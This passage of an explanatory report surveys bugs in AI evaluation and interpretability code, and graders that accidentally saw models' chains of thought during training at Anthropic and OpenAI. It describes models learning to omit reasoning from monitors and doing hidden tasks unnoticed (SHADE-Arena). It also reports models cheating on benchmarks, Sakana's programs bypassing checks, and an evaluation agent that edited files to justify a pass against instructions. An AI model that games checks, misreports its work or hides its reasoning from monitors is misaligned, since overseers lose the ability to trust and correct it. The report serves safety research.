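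Debatable scoring rules can also produce large differences in scores. In June 2026 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, eWeek reported that July. METR considers its test unreliable at the longer figure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell well down some rankings when evaluators counted its refusals as failures. Neither case involved a bug, but a reader who saw only one of the two scores could be badly misled about what the model can do.

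Anthropic's corrections to its Claude Opus 4.6 scores in February and March 2026 were all downward. After improving its methods for detecting cheating, it lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, from 53.1% to 53.0%, and its best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73%. Both are tests of general ability, and Anthropic was looking for unearned passes. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the more serious errors are attempts wrongly scored as failures, which a search for cheating would not find.

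## Errors in interpretability code

Interpretability code is harder to check than a benchmark's grader. When a grader rejects correct work, a person can check the work by hand, as CORE-Bench's developers did, but researchers seldom have a second way to measure a model's internal workings. A bug can go unnoticed even in careful work, and one at Anthropic made a new technique look better.

### Sparse autoencoders and dead features

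A sparse autoencoder turns a list x of a language model's intermediate numbers, or activations, into a longer list f of features, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each row of W_e, the encoder, holds the weights that detect one feature. Each column of W_d, the decoder, holds the pattern that feature adds to x̂. The constants b_e and b_d are biases. Training adjusts all of these to reduce a loss, which is the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the features that keeps most of them at zero.

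The penalty can push a feature's weighted sum below zero on every input, which makes the feature always zero. Small changes to its weights then make no difference to the loss, so training no longer changes them and the feature is dead. Dead features use computing power but contribute nothing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024 reported that more than half the features in a very large autoencoder can be dead, even with the team's earlier remedy of resampling, which gives dead features new weights.

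The January update introduced another remedy, "ghost grads", which adds a third part to the loss:

1. The program runs the autoencoder normally and records the residual, the part of x that the output failed to reproduce.
2. It marks a feature as dead if the feature has not been active for 2 million tokens. It then runs the autoencoder again with only the dead features, using an exponential function in place of the cut-off at zero, so that even a dead feature produces some output.
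3. It scales this output to half the size of the residual and measures how much the two differ.
4. It adds the difference to the loss, after adjusting its size, so that training pushes dead features towards explaining what the live ones miss.

Anthropic reported that ghost grads left very few dead features, often none. With equal numbers of live features, the autoencoders performed as well as or better than those trained with resampling. Ghost grads roughly doubled the computing needed, but the team thought this was often worthwhile because a smaller autoencoder with few dead features could replace a larger one with many.

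### A bug that improved the result

In February 2024 Anthropic disclosed a bug in its ghost grads code. For the first steps of training, the code marked every feature as dead, so all of them received the extra gradient meant for dead features. When the team fixed the bug, the training loss got worse, even with the ghost grads term excluded, so the bug had improved the two ordinary parts of the loss.

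This makes the January result weaker evidence for the technique as Anthropic described it. The bug was presumably present in those experiments, and if so, part of the benefit came from something the team had neither intended nor described. Someone who followed the description correctly would have built a different program and probably got a worse loss. Anthropic had justified ghost grads as a way to revive dead features, but that explanation was incomplete, because at the start of training the program also changed features that were not dead.

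The bug lowered the loss, so Anthropic could have kept it as a deliberate part of the method. But the team said they did not understand well why or when ghost grads helped. The team had seen a big improvement on one-layer language models but little difference in its first experiments on larger ones.

By March, Anthropic had made other changes to its training program, "including bug fixes", and several earlier techniques no longer gave a meaningful improvement. Notes on the January and February updates refer readers to the March update for the team's changed view of ghost grads. In April, Anthropic said it had stopped using both ghost grads and resampling because fewer than 1% of its features were now dead at the end of training. Ghost grads may have looked useful partly because they made up for faults elsewhere in the program, though the team did not say which changes had made them unnecessary.

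### Rare features that pointed the same way

A program that works as intended can also produce a strange result. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) reported that most features in its widest autoencoders were almost never active. Neel Nanda, a former member of Anthropic's interpretability team, rebuilt the system on another one-layer language model and reported his results in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. About 60% of his autoencoder's 16,384 features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000.

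The rare features had almost the same encoder weights. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the group's average was above 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same direction. On one input, 95% of the rare features were active at once. But their decoder patterns had little in common.

Nanda trained a second autoencoder from a different random start and found the same direction, with a similarity of 0.96. He guessed that it reflected something true rather than a quirk of training, but he could not work out what it meant. When he prevented the features from using that direction, a new group of rare features formed around another direction. A commenter suggested that the rare features were slowly dying. Each would settle on weights that kept it at zero for as much of the data as possible, and the same weights might be best for all of them.

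In the update that disclosed the ghost grads bug, Anthropic offered a more specific explanation of why the useless features had similar weights. Its program subtracted the decoder's bias, b_d, from x before applying the encoder. Some neurons in the language model are only weakly active throughout the data, and after the subtraction they gave the encoder a steady nonzero value on every input. Training can use these steady values to make a feature less active. If 100 such neurons each supply 0.1, a weight of −0.5 on each lowers the feature's sum by 5 on every input. Training pushed all the useless features to be less active, and they all had the same steady inputs, so they ended up with similar weights.

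Anthropic called this a potential explanation and confirmed some of its implications on larger models. If it is right, the shared direction was a side effect of the training setup rather than a bug, because the team had chosen to subtract the bias and the program did so correctly. The second random start could not have revealed this, because it changed the autoencoder's initial weights but kept the same language model, data and training procedure, so a side effect of the procedure would appear in both runs.

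The original paper reported the rare features but not their shared direction, which Nanda found when he rebuilt the system and compared the weights. He disclosed that his version had a bug. He had intended to keep every decoder pattern at length 1, because otherwise training can reduce the penalty by halving a feature's values and doubling its decoder pattern, without making anything sparser. His program restricted changes in length but never reset the length to 1, and he warned that this might have affected his other results.

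### Rerunning 30 interpretability studies

Rebuilding a system is slow, and few researchers do it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could check interpretability research by running its code. Their MechEvalAgent, which uses Anthropic's Claude Code, reads a project's report and code. It tries to reproduce the results in a fresh session that doesn't have the report. It also tests whether the findings hold for a new model or new data, and records its judgements on a pass-or-fail checklist.

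The team applied it to 30 research outputs. Ten were published projects by human researchers, and an AI research agent produced the other 20. Ten of the agent's outputs replicated known results, and the other ten explored open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm.

| Problem | Share of outputs |
|---|---|
| At least one failed check on reproducibility | Over 90% |
| At least one failed check on coherence | 80% |
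| No adequate measure of uncertainty or statistical significance | 80% |
| Code that did not follow the plan | 23.3% |
| Insufficient justification for choices or conclusions | 23.3% |
| An effect too small to support the conclusion | 6.7% |

On average, outputs failed 60% of the checks on how well the code ran and 27.3% of the checks on whether plan, code, results and conclusions agreed.

Some failures could have misled a reader. One AI-written study of how a model predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The study's code had used only the first 20 examples. Its report did not mention this, and the human judge missed the problem. Another AI-written report said its evidence "strongly supports" a hypothesis about which parts of a model perform a task, but when the code tested those parts alone, they achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance.

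Human judges using the same checklists found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 others. If all 51 are genuine, the judges overlooked more than a third of the known problems, although they spent an average of 2.2 hours on each output. One of the 20 problems that only the judges found was a figure in an AI-written report that was presented as covering the whole set of tasks but came from a single translation task.

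MechEvalAgent agreed with the judges on more than 80% of the checks. When it could not see the code, or could read it but not run it, agreement fell to about 45%, below the 50% expected from random answers to pass-or-fail questions. The restricted versions scored this low because they marked too many outputs as failing, so they raised false alarms as well as missing evidence. Part of the fall was inevitable, since some of the checks were about whether the code runs.

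These failure rates do not measure how often interpretability findings are wrong. Many failures were setup problems, such as missing packages, models that would not load, and arrays of the wrong shape. The research agent often hit such an error early and fixed it a few lines later. Two of the four code-quality checks were for repeated code and code irrelevant to the project, which need not affect a result. One human-written project lacked the code for two of its published analyses, and another included a notebook that would not open. Both faults prevent checking, but neither shows that a published number is wrong.

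Two-thirds of the outputs came from an AI agent, and their weaknesses may differ from those of human work. All 20 AI-written outputs failed the check on statistical significance, compared with 40% of the human-written ones. The three human judges also co-wrote the study, and each output had only one judge. They rated MechEvalAgent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but outside judges might have rated them lower.

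The researchers also ran MechEvalAgent three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one. This rule favoured finding more problems, and some of the 51 extra problems may have appeared in only one run. The agent could also be too lenient. In early tests, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions.

### When a library and a model disagree

Many interpretability projects depend on a shared library to read a model's activations. Nanda's TransformerLens originally did this by rewriting each type of model in its own code. Other libraries, such as NNsight, work directly on the code distributed by Hugging Face, whose library of openly available models is the most widely used. A rewritten model may differ from the original, and a script that uses the original code can break when Hugging Face changes it.

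The second problem occurred with version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library. Dumas (2025) reports that a change to the Qwen and Llama models "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments". The models' layers had previously returned a package of items with the activations first, but now returned only the activations. A script that took the first item would still run, but it could get the activations for only the first text in a batch. Dumas's own library, nnterp, tests the shape of each model's outputs when it loads the model, and this test detected the change on the first day.

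TransformerLens has corrected several mismatches of the first kind, according to its *Releases*. The developers urged everyone to update to version 2.2.0 immediately because it "greatly improves model accuracy across the board". Version 2.8.1 corrected a setting that Llama 3.1 uses to represent word order, and version 2.10.0 brought another large improvement in accuracy. The developers labelled reports of such mismatches "implementation-inaccuracy". In one report with that label, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests*, a user asked whether the library had two kinds of attention layer in the wrong order in Google's Gemma 2.

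Some differences are deliberate. The old TransformerLens loader rearranges a model's weights to make them easier to analyse, which changes the activations but should leave the predictions the same. A researcher who compares the activations with Hugging Face's will therefore see a mismatch even when nothing is wrong.

Small mismatches are also easy to dismiss as rounding error. TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide recommends repeating the comparison with more precise arithmetic, which shrinks a rounding difference about a hundred-million-fold but leaves one caused by a bug the same size. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* says that when a model fails the comparison by about 0.001 or more, the cause is almost always one of a few recurring bugs. Rounding can still matter in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. TransformerLens'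 *Special Cases* warns that a tiny error can change which sub-networks the model selects and so become much larger.

In April 2026 TransformerLens switched to running Hugging Face's original code and checking its own outputs against it. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) called any divergence from Hugging Face's version "a latent source of bugs". The old loader still works, but the developers have switched off its end-to-end tests because of a fault in their testing system. The contributing guide warns that changes to the loader are "essentially untested" end to end.

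### What a lack of corrections can mean

These mismatches are well documented, but their effect on published findings is not. Dumas names none of the experiments affected by the Hugging Face change, and Larson's announcement does not link the old mismatches to particular results. The TransformerLens project page lists well-known research that used the library, most of it from 2023. The broader inaccuracies fixed in version 2.2.0 might have affected the 2023 work, but the errors in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 cannot have, because neither model existed yet.

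Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) misprinted the range of random starting values for an autoencoder's decoder as ±1/n instead of ±1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. With 4,096 inputs, the misprinted formula gives starting values 64 times too small. A one-line correction, published the same year, appears at the top of the post.

A field may have few corrections or retractions because its errors are rare or too small to change any conclusions, because few people rerun the work, or because those who find a bug fix the software and never return to the papers. Interpretability researchers publish many results in blog posts and informal updates, which they can revise without a retraction. Anthropic asks readers to treat its updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. It disclosed the ghost grads bug in one of these updates, and a group that publishes only finished papers might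 never have mentioned it. Counting corrections would then make the more open group look less reliable.

### No second measurement of a feature

Researchers usually have no independent evidence against which to check a feature they find inside a language model. In the earlier cases, they could compare satellite temperatures with weather balloon measurements, and biochemical experiments conflicted with Chang's protein structures. Researchers can build small test models whose mechanisms they know, but they can't build a large commercial model with a known list of features.

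In its April 2024 update, Anthropic said it lacked a "gold-standard method" for judging an autoencoder and used the training loss as a substitute. Such substitutes can mislead. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described autoencoders trained with a different penalty, which had fewer active features, and often far fewer, for the same accuracy. They scored better on the usual measures, but their features were much harder to interpret, which the team could see only by looking at them.

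Looking at the features would not reveal every bug. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which it is most active. Suppose a script shifts the index by one, so that the texts for feature 98 appear under feature 97. Each group of texts would still have a clear theme, so the names would look convincing, but they would all be attached to the wrong features, like the gene names in the Duke cisplatin list. Researchers could expose the error by changing feature 97 inside the model and finding that the output does not change as they would expect from its name.

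Tools trained to read activations can also adapt to a mistake. A tuned lens, for example, is trained to turn a middle layer's activations into a next-token prediction that matches the model's final output. If a script supplied layer 11 instead of layer 10, the lens would learn to translate layer 11 and still give sensible predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even a correctly built lens shows only what information is present, not whether the model uses it. Classifiers trained on activations can also learn from leaked labels, as the tumour-microbe models did.

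A safety monitor built on any of these tools would also depend on the code that runs the model. An update to that code could break the monitor even if nobody had edited the monitor itself, much as the Hugging Face change broke researchers' scripts.

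## Reasoning traces exposed to graders by mistake

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed a bug that may have changed the models themselves, whereas a bug in an interpretability script only misleads researchers about a model. During training, graders that were meant to score only the models' work could also see the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's tests found no clear harm. Anthropic at first did not know what the effect had been, and later seems to have concluded that it was substantial for one model. Fixing the code protects future training but does not remove anything the affected models learned because of the bug.

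### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another AI model can monitor this text for signs of trouble. Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect what the model is doing or intends. In an OpenAI experiment, a model had to make programs pass their tests, and a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions was very good at catching attempts to cheat.

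Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Each attempt is called an episode, and its score is called the reward.

Suppose a model cannot fix a program and writes in its chain of thought that it will change the tests instead. A grader that sees only the test results gives it a high score, but a monitor can still read about the cheating. A grader that also sees the chain of thought may give it a low score. Training can then teach the model either to stop changing the tests or to keep changing them without writing about it, which gives the monitor less evidence.

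For this reason, developers try not to reward or penalise the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that monitorability may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

Both companies had made safety claims that depended on this, though to different degrees. In March 2026 OpenAI listed chain-of-thought monitoring among its layers of defence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough).

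Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assessed Claude Mythos Preview, relied less on the chain of thought. Anthropic had little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It claimed only that if the chain of thought does not mention a topic, the model is probably not reasoning about that topic in many successive steps. Anthropic also concluded, with moderate confidence, that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out complex tasks in secret. This conclusion rested partly on tests of whether the model could keep things out of its chain of thought. Training on the chain of thought could change the results of those tests.

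### Anthropic's errors

The smaller of Anthropic's two known errors at that point affected Claude Opus 4.6. It exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. "CoT" stands for chain of thought.

In the April report, Anthropic disclosed a much larger "technical error" that gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. In those episodes, the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface, doing office work or solving a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave no percentage for them.

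The harm depended on what calculated the reward. A script that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same reward with or without the reasoning. But in some cases the reasoning went to preference models, AI models trained to judge which of several responses is better. A preference model might give a lower score to an attempt whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, even if the result looks fine. Anthropic acknowledged that the error would have put some training pressure on the chain of thought.

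Anthropic kept finding leaks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave new estimates for several models, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes:

| Model | Estimated share of training episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

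The August figures count only episodes that Anthropic actually trained on, which may be why the figure for Mythos Preview is below 8%. Mowshowitz describes them all as lower bounds. Anthropic said it had believed that almost every source of leakage was removed, but then found more. Webull, an investment platform, reported that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

Some of the pressure on Claude's reasoning came from decisions rather than bugs. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4, had its reasoning exposed, which Redwood attributes to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid this. Anthropic also starts training each model on transcripts from earlier ones, and it had filtered some of those transcripts with tools that could read the reasoning. Some models earlier in this line had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview's chain of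 thought would therefore have been under some pressure of this kind even without the bug.

### The effect on Mythos Preview

One result in the April report was consistent with damage from the exposure. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model has to complete a hidden task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. Earlier Claude models had almost never succeeded when they wrote long chains of thought, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic called this a "modest but notable" change in the model's ability to control what it writes.

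The bug may have caused this, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, and greater capability alone might make a model better at keeping a secret. In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August, according to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic believed the leaks had substantially damaged monitorability and cited SHADE-Arena as evidence, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

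In another, more reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. If the model had been hiding information in its choice of words, the paraphrase should have removed it and lowered the score. But the test cannot detect information the model has learned to leave out of its reasoning.

Redwood thinks training on the chain of thought mostly changes what a model tends to mention, and does less to improve its ability to solve hard problems without writing anything down. If so, Anthropic's weaker claim, about reasoning that takes many steps, holds up fairly well. A model can leave out a motive more easily than a long plan, because it can act on the motive without working through it in writing.

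Anthropic said that the errors in its training and safety processes did not pose significant risks for a model this capable, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Redwood mostly agreed about the present risk. It did not think the incidents were typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company had not made monitorability a top priority. It also guessed that the bugs were not the main reason Claude's chain of thought reveals less than those of OpenAI's models. Claude sometimes thinks in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to see, so training on answers may also shape its reasoning.

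### OpenAI's scan of its training runs

In the same review, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had not always done so. The company had built a system to detect automatically when chains of thought were being graded, and a scan of past runs found graders that could read them. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. These graders had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes.

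OpenAI gave Redwood an early draft. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the company's evidence that the models were still monitorable:

- Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders that could not.
- A published measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 Instant again, and the score did not change. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
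- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately let the reasoning affect the reward, to see how much training it takes to change properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds. The amounts it tried did not change them substantially. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the training of any released model had.

Redwood mostly accepted the analysis. News of the bug had raised extra concern about deploying these models, and Redwood's reviewer judged that the evidence removed 80% of it. A large effect should have shown up in at least one of the tests, but none of them showed one.

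Redwood's review relied on OpenAI for all its data. OpenAI's post at first lacked crucial information, and the company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions. But it did not publish how much reinforcement learning it had done, which is commercially sensitive, and it gave no evidence for some of its other claims. Redwood found the post convincing for readers who trust OpenAI to report fairly, but not for anyone who suspects it of choosing favourable results.

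### Effects the tests could miss

Redwood was still concerned about a rare effect. If a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the reward only in those, the grader's average scores would barely change. Training could still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals, while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same.

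In GPT-5.4 Thinking, this would involve 0.1% of 1.5% of episodes, or 15 per million. (The review gives 150, a multiplication error.) That effect is far too small for OpenAI's comparison of graders to detect. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning may disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions are worded differently, so Redwood thought even a 1% effect could go unnoticed.

Even a small fraction of a huge training run can be a lot of training. Redwood guessed that the run might have covered ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning swayed the reward in 1% of the affected episodes, that would be about 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more than almost any published study has used to test how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI's experiments partly address this concern, but they measured other properties of the reasoning. A model might learn to omit a rare, alarming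 sentence much faster or more slowly than it learns to sound confident.

The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying things. OpenAI's staff thought the scenario with power-seeking goals was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Even if it had happened, Redwood expected the chain of thought to reveal most attempts at harmful actions about as well as before. The main loss would be early evidence that a model had dangerous goals.

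### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood estimated that someone could have noticed Anthropic's larger error with a few hours of work when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It also estimated that one person would have needed a couple of weeks to set up a process for catching such errors before training. These were an outsider's guesses, and the reviewers called them wild speculation.

The simplest check was to read exactly what the reward code received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 will miss them all only about once in 4,000 tries. The check would very probably have worked for Mythos Preview, at a rate of either 8% or 5.1%. Redwood had assumed that the 8% figure also applied to Opus 4.6, but if Anthropic's later estimate of 0.2% is right, 100 episodes would have had only an 18% chance of including a faulty one, and a 95% chance would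 have required about 1,500. The check also works only if the reader knows that the reasoning should not be there.

Redwood also proposed a test that a program could run on many more episodes. The program takes a finished episode, changes only the chain of thought and calculates the reward again. This is a known-answer test, because the actions and the answer are the same and so the reward should be too. Some graders give slightly different scores each time, so the program has to look for changes larger than that.

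The result depends on what the program substitutes for the original reasoning. If it swaps one harmless passage for another, a preference model may give both the same score even though the reasoning is part of its input. Inserting a confession of cheating or a stated goal of gaining power would be a stronger test. It would also address part of Redwood's concern about OpenAI, because the program could insert such rare sentences into thousands of episodes instead of waiting for a model to write them. If the rewards did not change, the grader probably did not train the model to omit such sentences.

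Researchers can read the grader's input to see whether it includes the reasoning, and change the reasoning to see whether the score changes. The second check alone can miss an exposure, because a grader can receive the reasoning without its score changing in the test.

### Fixing the code but not the model

After Willoughby and his colleagues corrected the NMR script, chemists could rerun it on their old files and get the right chemical shifts. But correcting a reward function doesn't fix a model already trained with the faulty version. To remove the effect completely, the developer has to go back to a copy of the model saved before the error and retrain it.

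A different bug affected the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had prepared conversations in which the AI's side already contained bad behaviour, to teach the model to admit it. The model was supposed to learn only from the admissions, but a bug gave every AI turn full weight, so it learned the bad behaviour as well. At that stage it was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable point to continue harmful behaviour that someone else had written into its side of a conversation. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the faulty data, according to the August report as quoted by Mowshowitz.

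Tests of an affected model cannot fully replace retraining, because they often rely on text that the bug may have changed. If a model never mentions a dangerous goal, it may not have one, or it may have learned not to write about it. A bias score of 0 on BBQ was also ambiguous, but Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity by checking whether the models had answered the questions. There is no similar way to check what Mythos Preview would have written if graders had never seen its reasoning.

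The effects may also spread to later models. Both companies train some models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a habit of leaving things out could pass to a model whose own graders never saw its reasoning.

Preventing leaks would not be enough to keep models monitorable. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental leakage as one of several threats. Another is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training on one can affect the other. Redwood thought such effects could easily matter more than OpenAI's bug. In its November study, OpenAI found that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. In December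 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its tests of unreleased models showed a similar trend.

Further training may repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for containing information about the model's own output, without using a monitor's verdict. The method improved monitorability in all three deliberately degraded test models, including one trained against a monitor. A developer could try it on a model affected by a leak, but only if they knew about the leak. It could make the model's future reasoning more informative, but it could not recover warnings the model might have written during its original safety tests.

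## How the errors were found and why they lasted

People outside the original team exposed most of the errors in the table, often after noticing a mismatch between two numbers. The errors lasted partly because outsiders lacked the code or data, and probably also because people check a result less carefully when they expected it. The times in the table run from publication, or from when the error entered the program, until someone noticed a fault.

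| Case | Kind of error | Time until found | Who found it | What gave it away | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy for breast cancer | Real data recoded as "unknown" | Months | The authors | Further analysis | Stood, though they retracted the paper |
| Illness and divorce | Missing values read as divorces | Months | Outside sociologists | Their own, much lower estimate | Shrank |
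| Debt and growth | Formula left out five rows | 3 years | Outside student | Could not reproduce the averages | Shrank, mostly for other reasons |
| Cost of climate change | Wrong currency conversion in the data | About 1 year | Outside economists | Removing one country | Shrank |
| Protein structures | Swapped labels | 5 years | Another laboratory | Conflicting structure | Fell |
| Satellite temperatures | Correction with the wrong sign | 7 years | Rival group | Conflicting record | Shrank |
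| Duke cancer signatures | Shifted list, reversed labels, later a finding of misconduct | Months | Outside statisticians | Could not reproduce the results | Fell |
| Tumour microbes | Human DNA counted as bacterial, leaked labels | 3 years | Outside researchers | Implausible species | Fell |
| Brain-imaging tool | Simulated noise too weak at the edges | 15 years | Outside statisticians | Test on resting people | Unknown for most papers |
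| NMR script | Wrong file order | 5 years | Outside student | Answer changed with the computer | Unknown for most papers |
| Chinchilla scaling law | Optimiser stopped early | 2 years | Outside researchers | Conflict with the paper's other methods | Stood |
| METR time horizons | Unwanted penalty on the slope | About 1 year | Unclear | Unclear | Stood |
| CORE-Bench score | Grader rejected correct answers | Days | Outside researcher | Failed attempts that looked correct | Fell |
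| Sakana's GPU programs | Programs bypassed the check | Days | Outside users | Programs ran slowly | Fell |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests rejected correct solutions | 1 to 2 years | OpenAI, its creator | Scores stopped rising | Shrank |
| Ghost grads | Every feature treated as dead | 1 month | The authors | Unclear | Shrank |
| Anthropic's exposed reasoning | Graders could read it | Months | Anthropic | Unclear | Shrank |
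| OpenAI's exposed reasoning | Graders could read it | Months | OpenAI | Automatic scan | Stood, on OpenAI's evidence |

### What exposed the errors

Outsiders exposed 12 of these 18 errors and the original teams exposed five. In eight cases the clue was a disagreement between numbers that should have matched. In seven of those eight, people reanalysed the same data, reran the same software or compared two parts of the same paper. The eighth, the protein structures, involved a new experiment and was the only one of the 18 errors exposed by replication in the strict sense, with new data.

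Peer reviewers caught none of the errors before publication, but the table cannot show how often review works, because errors that reviewers catch don't get published. Expert review after publication was more useful. According to the retraction notice quoted by Retraction Watch, Nature's reviewers confirmed that the criticisms of the tumour-microbe paper were sound enough to undermine its conclusions. By then the reviewers had the critics' full analysis. Some of the AI results, such as Sakana's, were company announcements that no journal had reviewed.

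The four errors that lasted five years or more were all in supporting steps: converting X-ray brightness, correcting for satellite drift, setting a cluster threshold and matching files. Readers tend to take such steps for granted. The researchers also reused the code for years, so each new result contained the same error and agreed with the earlier ones.

### Access to code and data

People often suspected an error without seeing the authors' files, but they usually needed those files to find the cause. Besiroglu and colleagues showed from a published chart alone that the Chinchilla formula was wrong, and learned why when one of its authors explained. Herndon needed the debt spreadsheet to find the cause, and the sociologists needed the divorce study's analysis file.

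The Duke data were public but poorly labelled. One file had no gene names, so Baggerly and Coombes matched each of its 8,958 rows to public measurements. They also cite a survey of 18 papers in Nature Genetics, a journal that required authors to deposit their raw data. Outsiders still could not have reproduced ten of those papers, even in principle.

Missing details also force outsiders to guess at some of the steps, which lets authors blame any disagreement on a wrong guess. Potti et al. (2007) admitted that a software problem had shifted their gene list by one row, but argued that the critics had not followed their methods precisely.

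Open code is not enough to expose errors either. Chemists had used the NMR script for five years before Luo noticed the problem in its output. The Hawaiʻi team was just about to publish a study that used the script (University of Hawaiʻi, *UH team finds NMR computation glitch*, 2019).

An author's reputation can also delay the discovery of an error. Herndon chose the debt paper for a class assignment. He told the BBC in *Reinhart, Rogoff... and Herndon* that when his numbers did not match the paper's, he suspected a mistake in his own work rather than in that of two famous economists.

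After someone found an error, how long it lasted depended mostly on the authors' response. Mears and Wentz told the UAH team about the wrong sign in May 2005, according to Christy et al. (2007), and UAH posted a corrected record that August. At Duke, the trials ended about four years after the first queries. But The Duke Chronicle reported that the journal retracted the cisplatin paper within three weeks of Nevins telling his co-authors that it needed to be retracted.

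### Why famous cases mislead

Authors probably find a larger share of their own errors than the table's five in 18. The table includes only errors that somebody found, usually in results that many people cared about, and it leaves out those that authors fixed before publishing. An outsider who overturns a famous result also gets more attention than an author who corrects an obscure one. The breast cancer paper had been cited only once when its authors retracted it, according to Retraction Watch, while the tumour-microbe paper had hundreds of citations.

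The AI errors were found within two years, and some within days. It helped that outsiders could run Sakana's programs as soon as the company released them. But the field is also young. A benchmark from 2024 is too recent to contain an error that has lasted 15 years, so the errors that take longest to find are still undiscovered.

*Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) describes 18 coding errors in released forensic software that helps interpret mixed DNA samples. In every case, someone noticed an unexpected result and then worked through the calculations until they reached the faulty lines. This suggests that errors are often found through unexpected results, so errors with unsurprising results may still be there.

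### The Ferman and Finamor experiment

The World Bank experiment by Ferman and Finamor tested whether surprise helps people find bugs. It ran in 2024 and 2025 with 1,036 applicants who agreed to share their data. Each applicant estimated the effect of the invented teaching programme in two states, one after the other, and could mistake the missing-value code 99 for a real test score.

Applicants who left the 99s in the data got a false effect that was positive in one state and negative in the other. The researchers randomly assigned which state came first. More than 87% of applicants had predicted an effect between 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations, so a positive result looked right and a negative one was surprising. The main analysis covers the 788 applicants who had shown they could run a regression.

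| Comparison | Increase in detection with a surprising result | Two-sided p-value | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question only, as planned | 1.03 points | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| People who first caught the error on the second question | 1.46 points | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Both combined | 1.41 points | 0.051 | 0.028 |

The detection rate was 7.8% when the first result looked right, so the combined increase of 1.41 percentage points is a relative increase of 18%, which Ferman and Finamor describe as "almost 20%". The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if surprise had no effect. The researchers had planned to use a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

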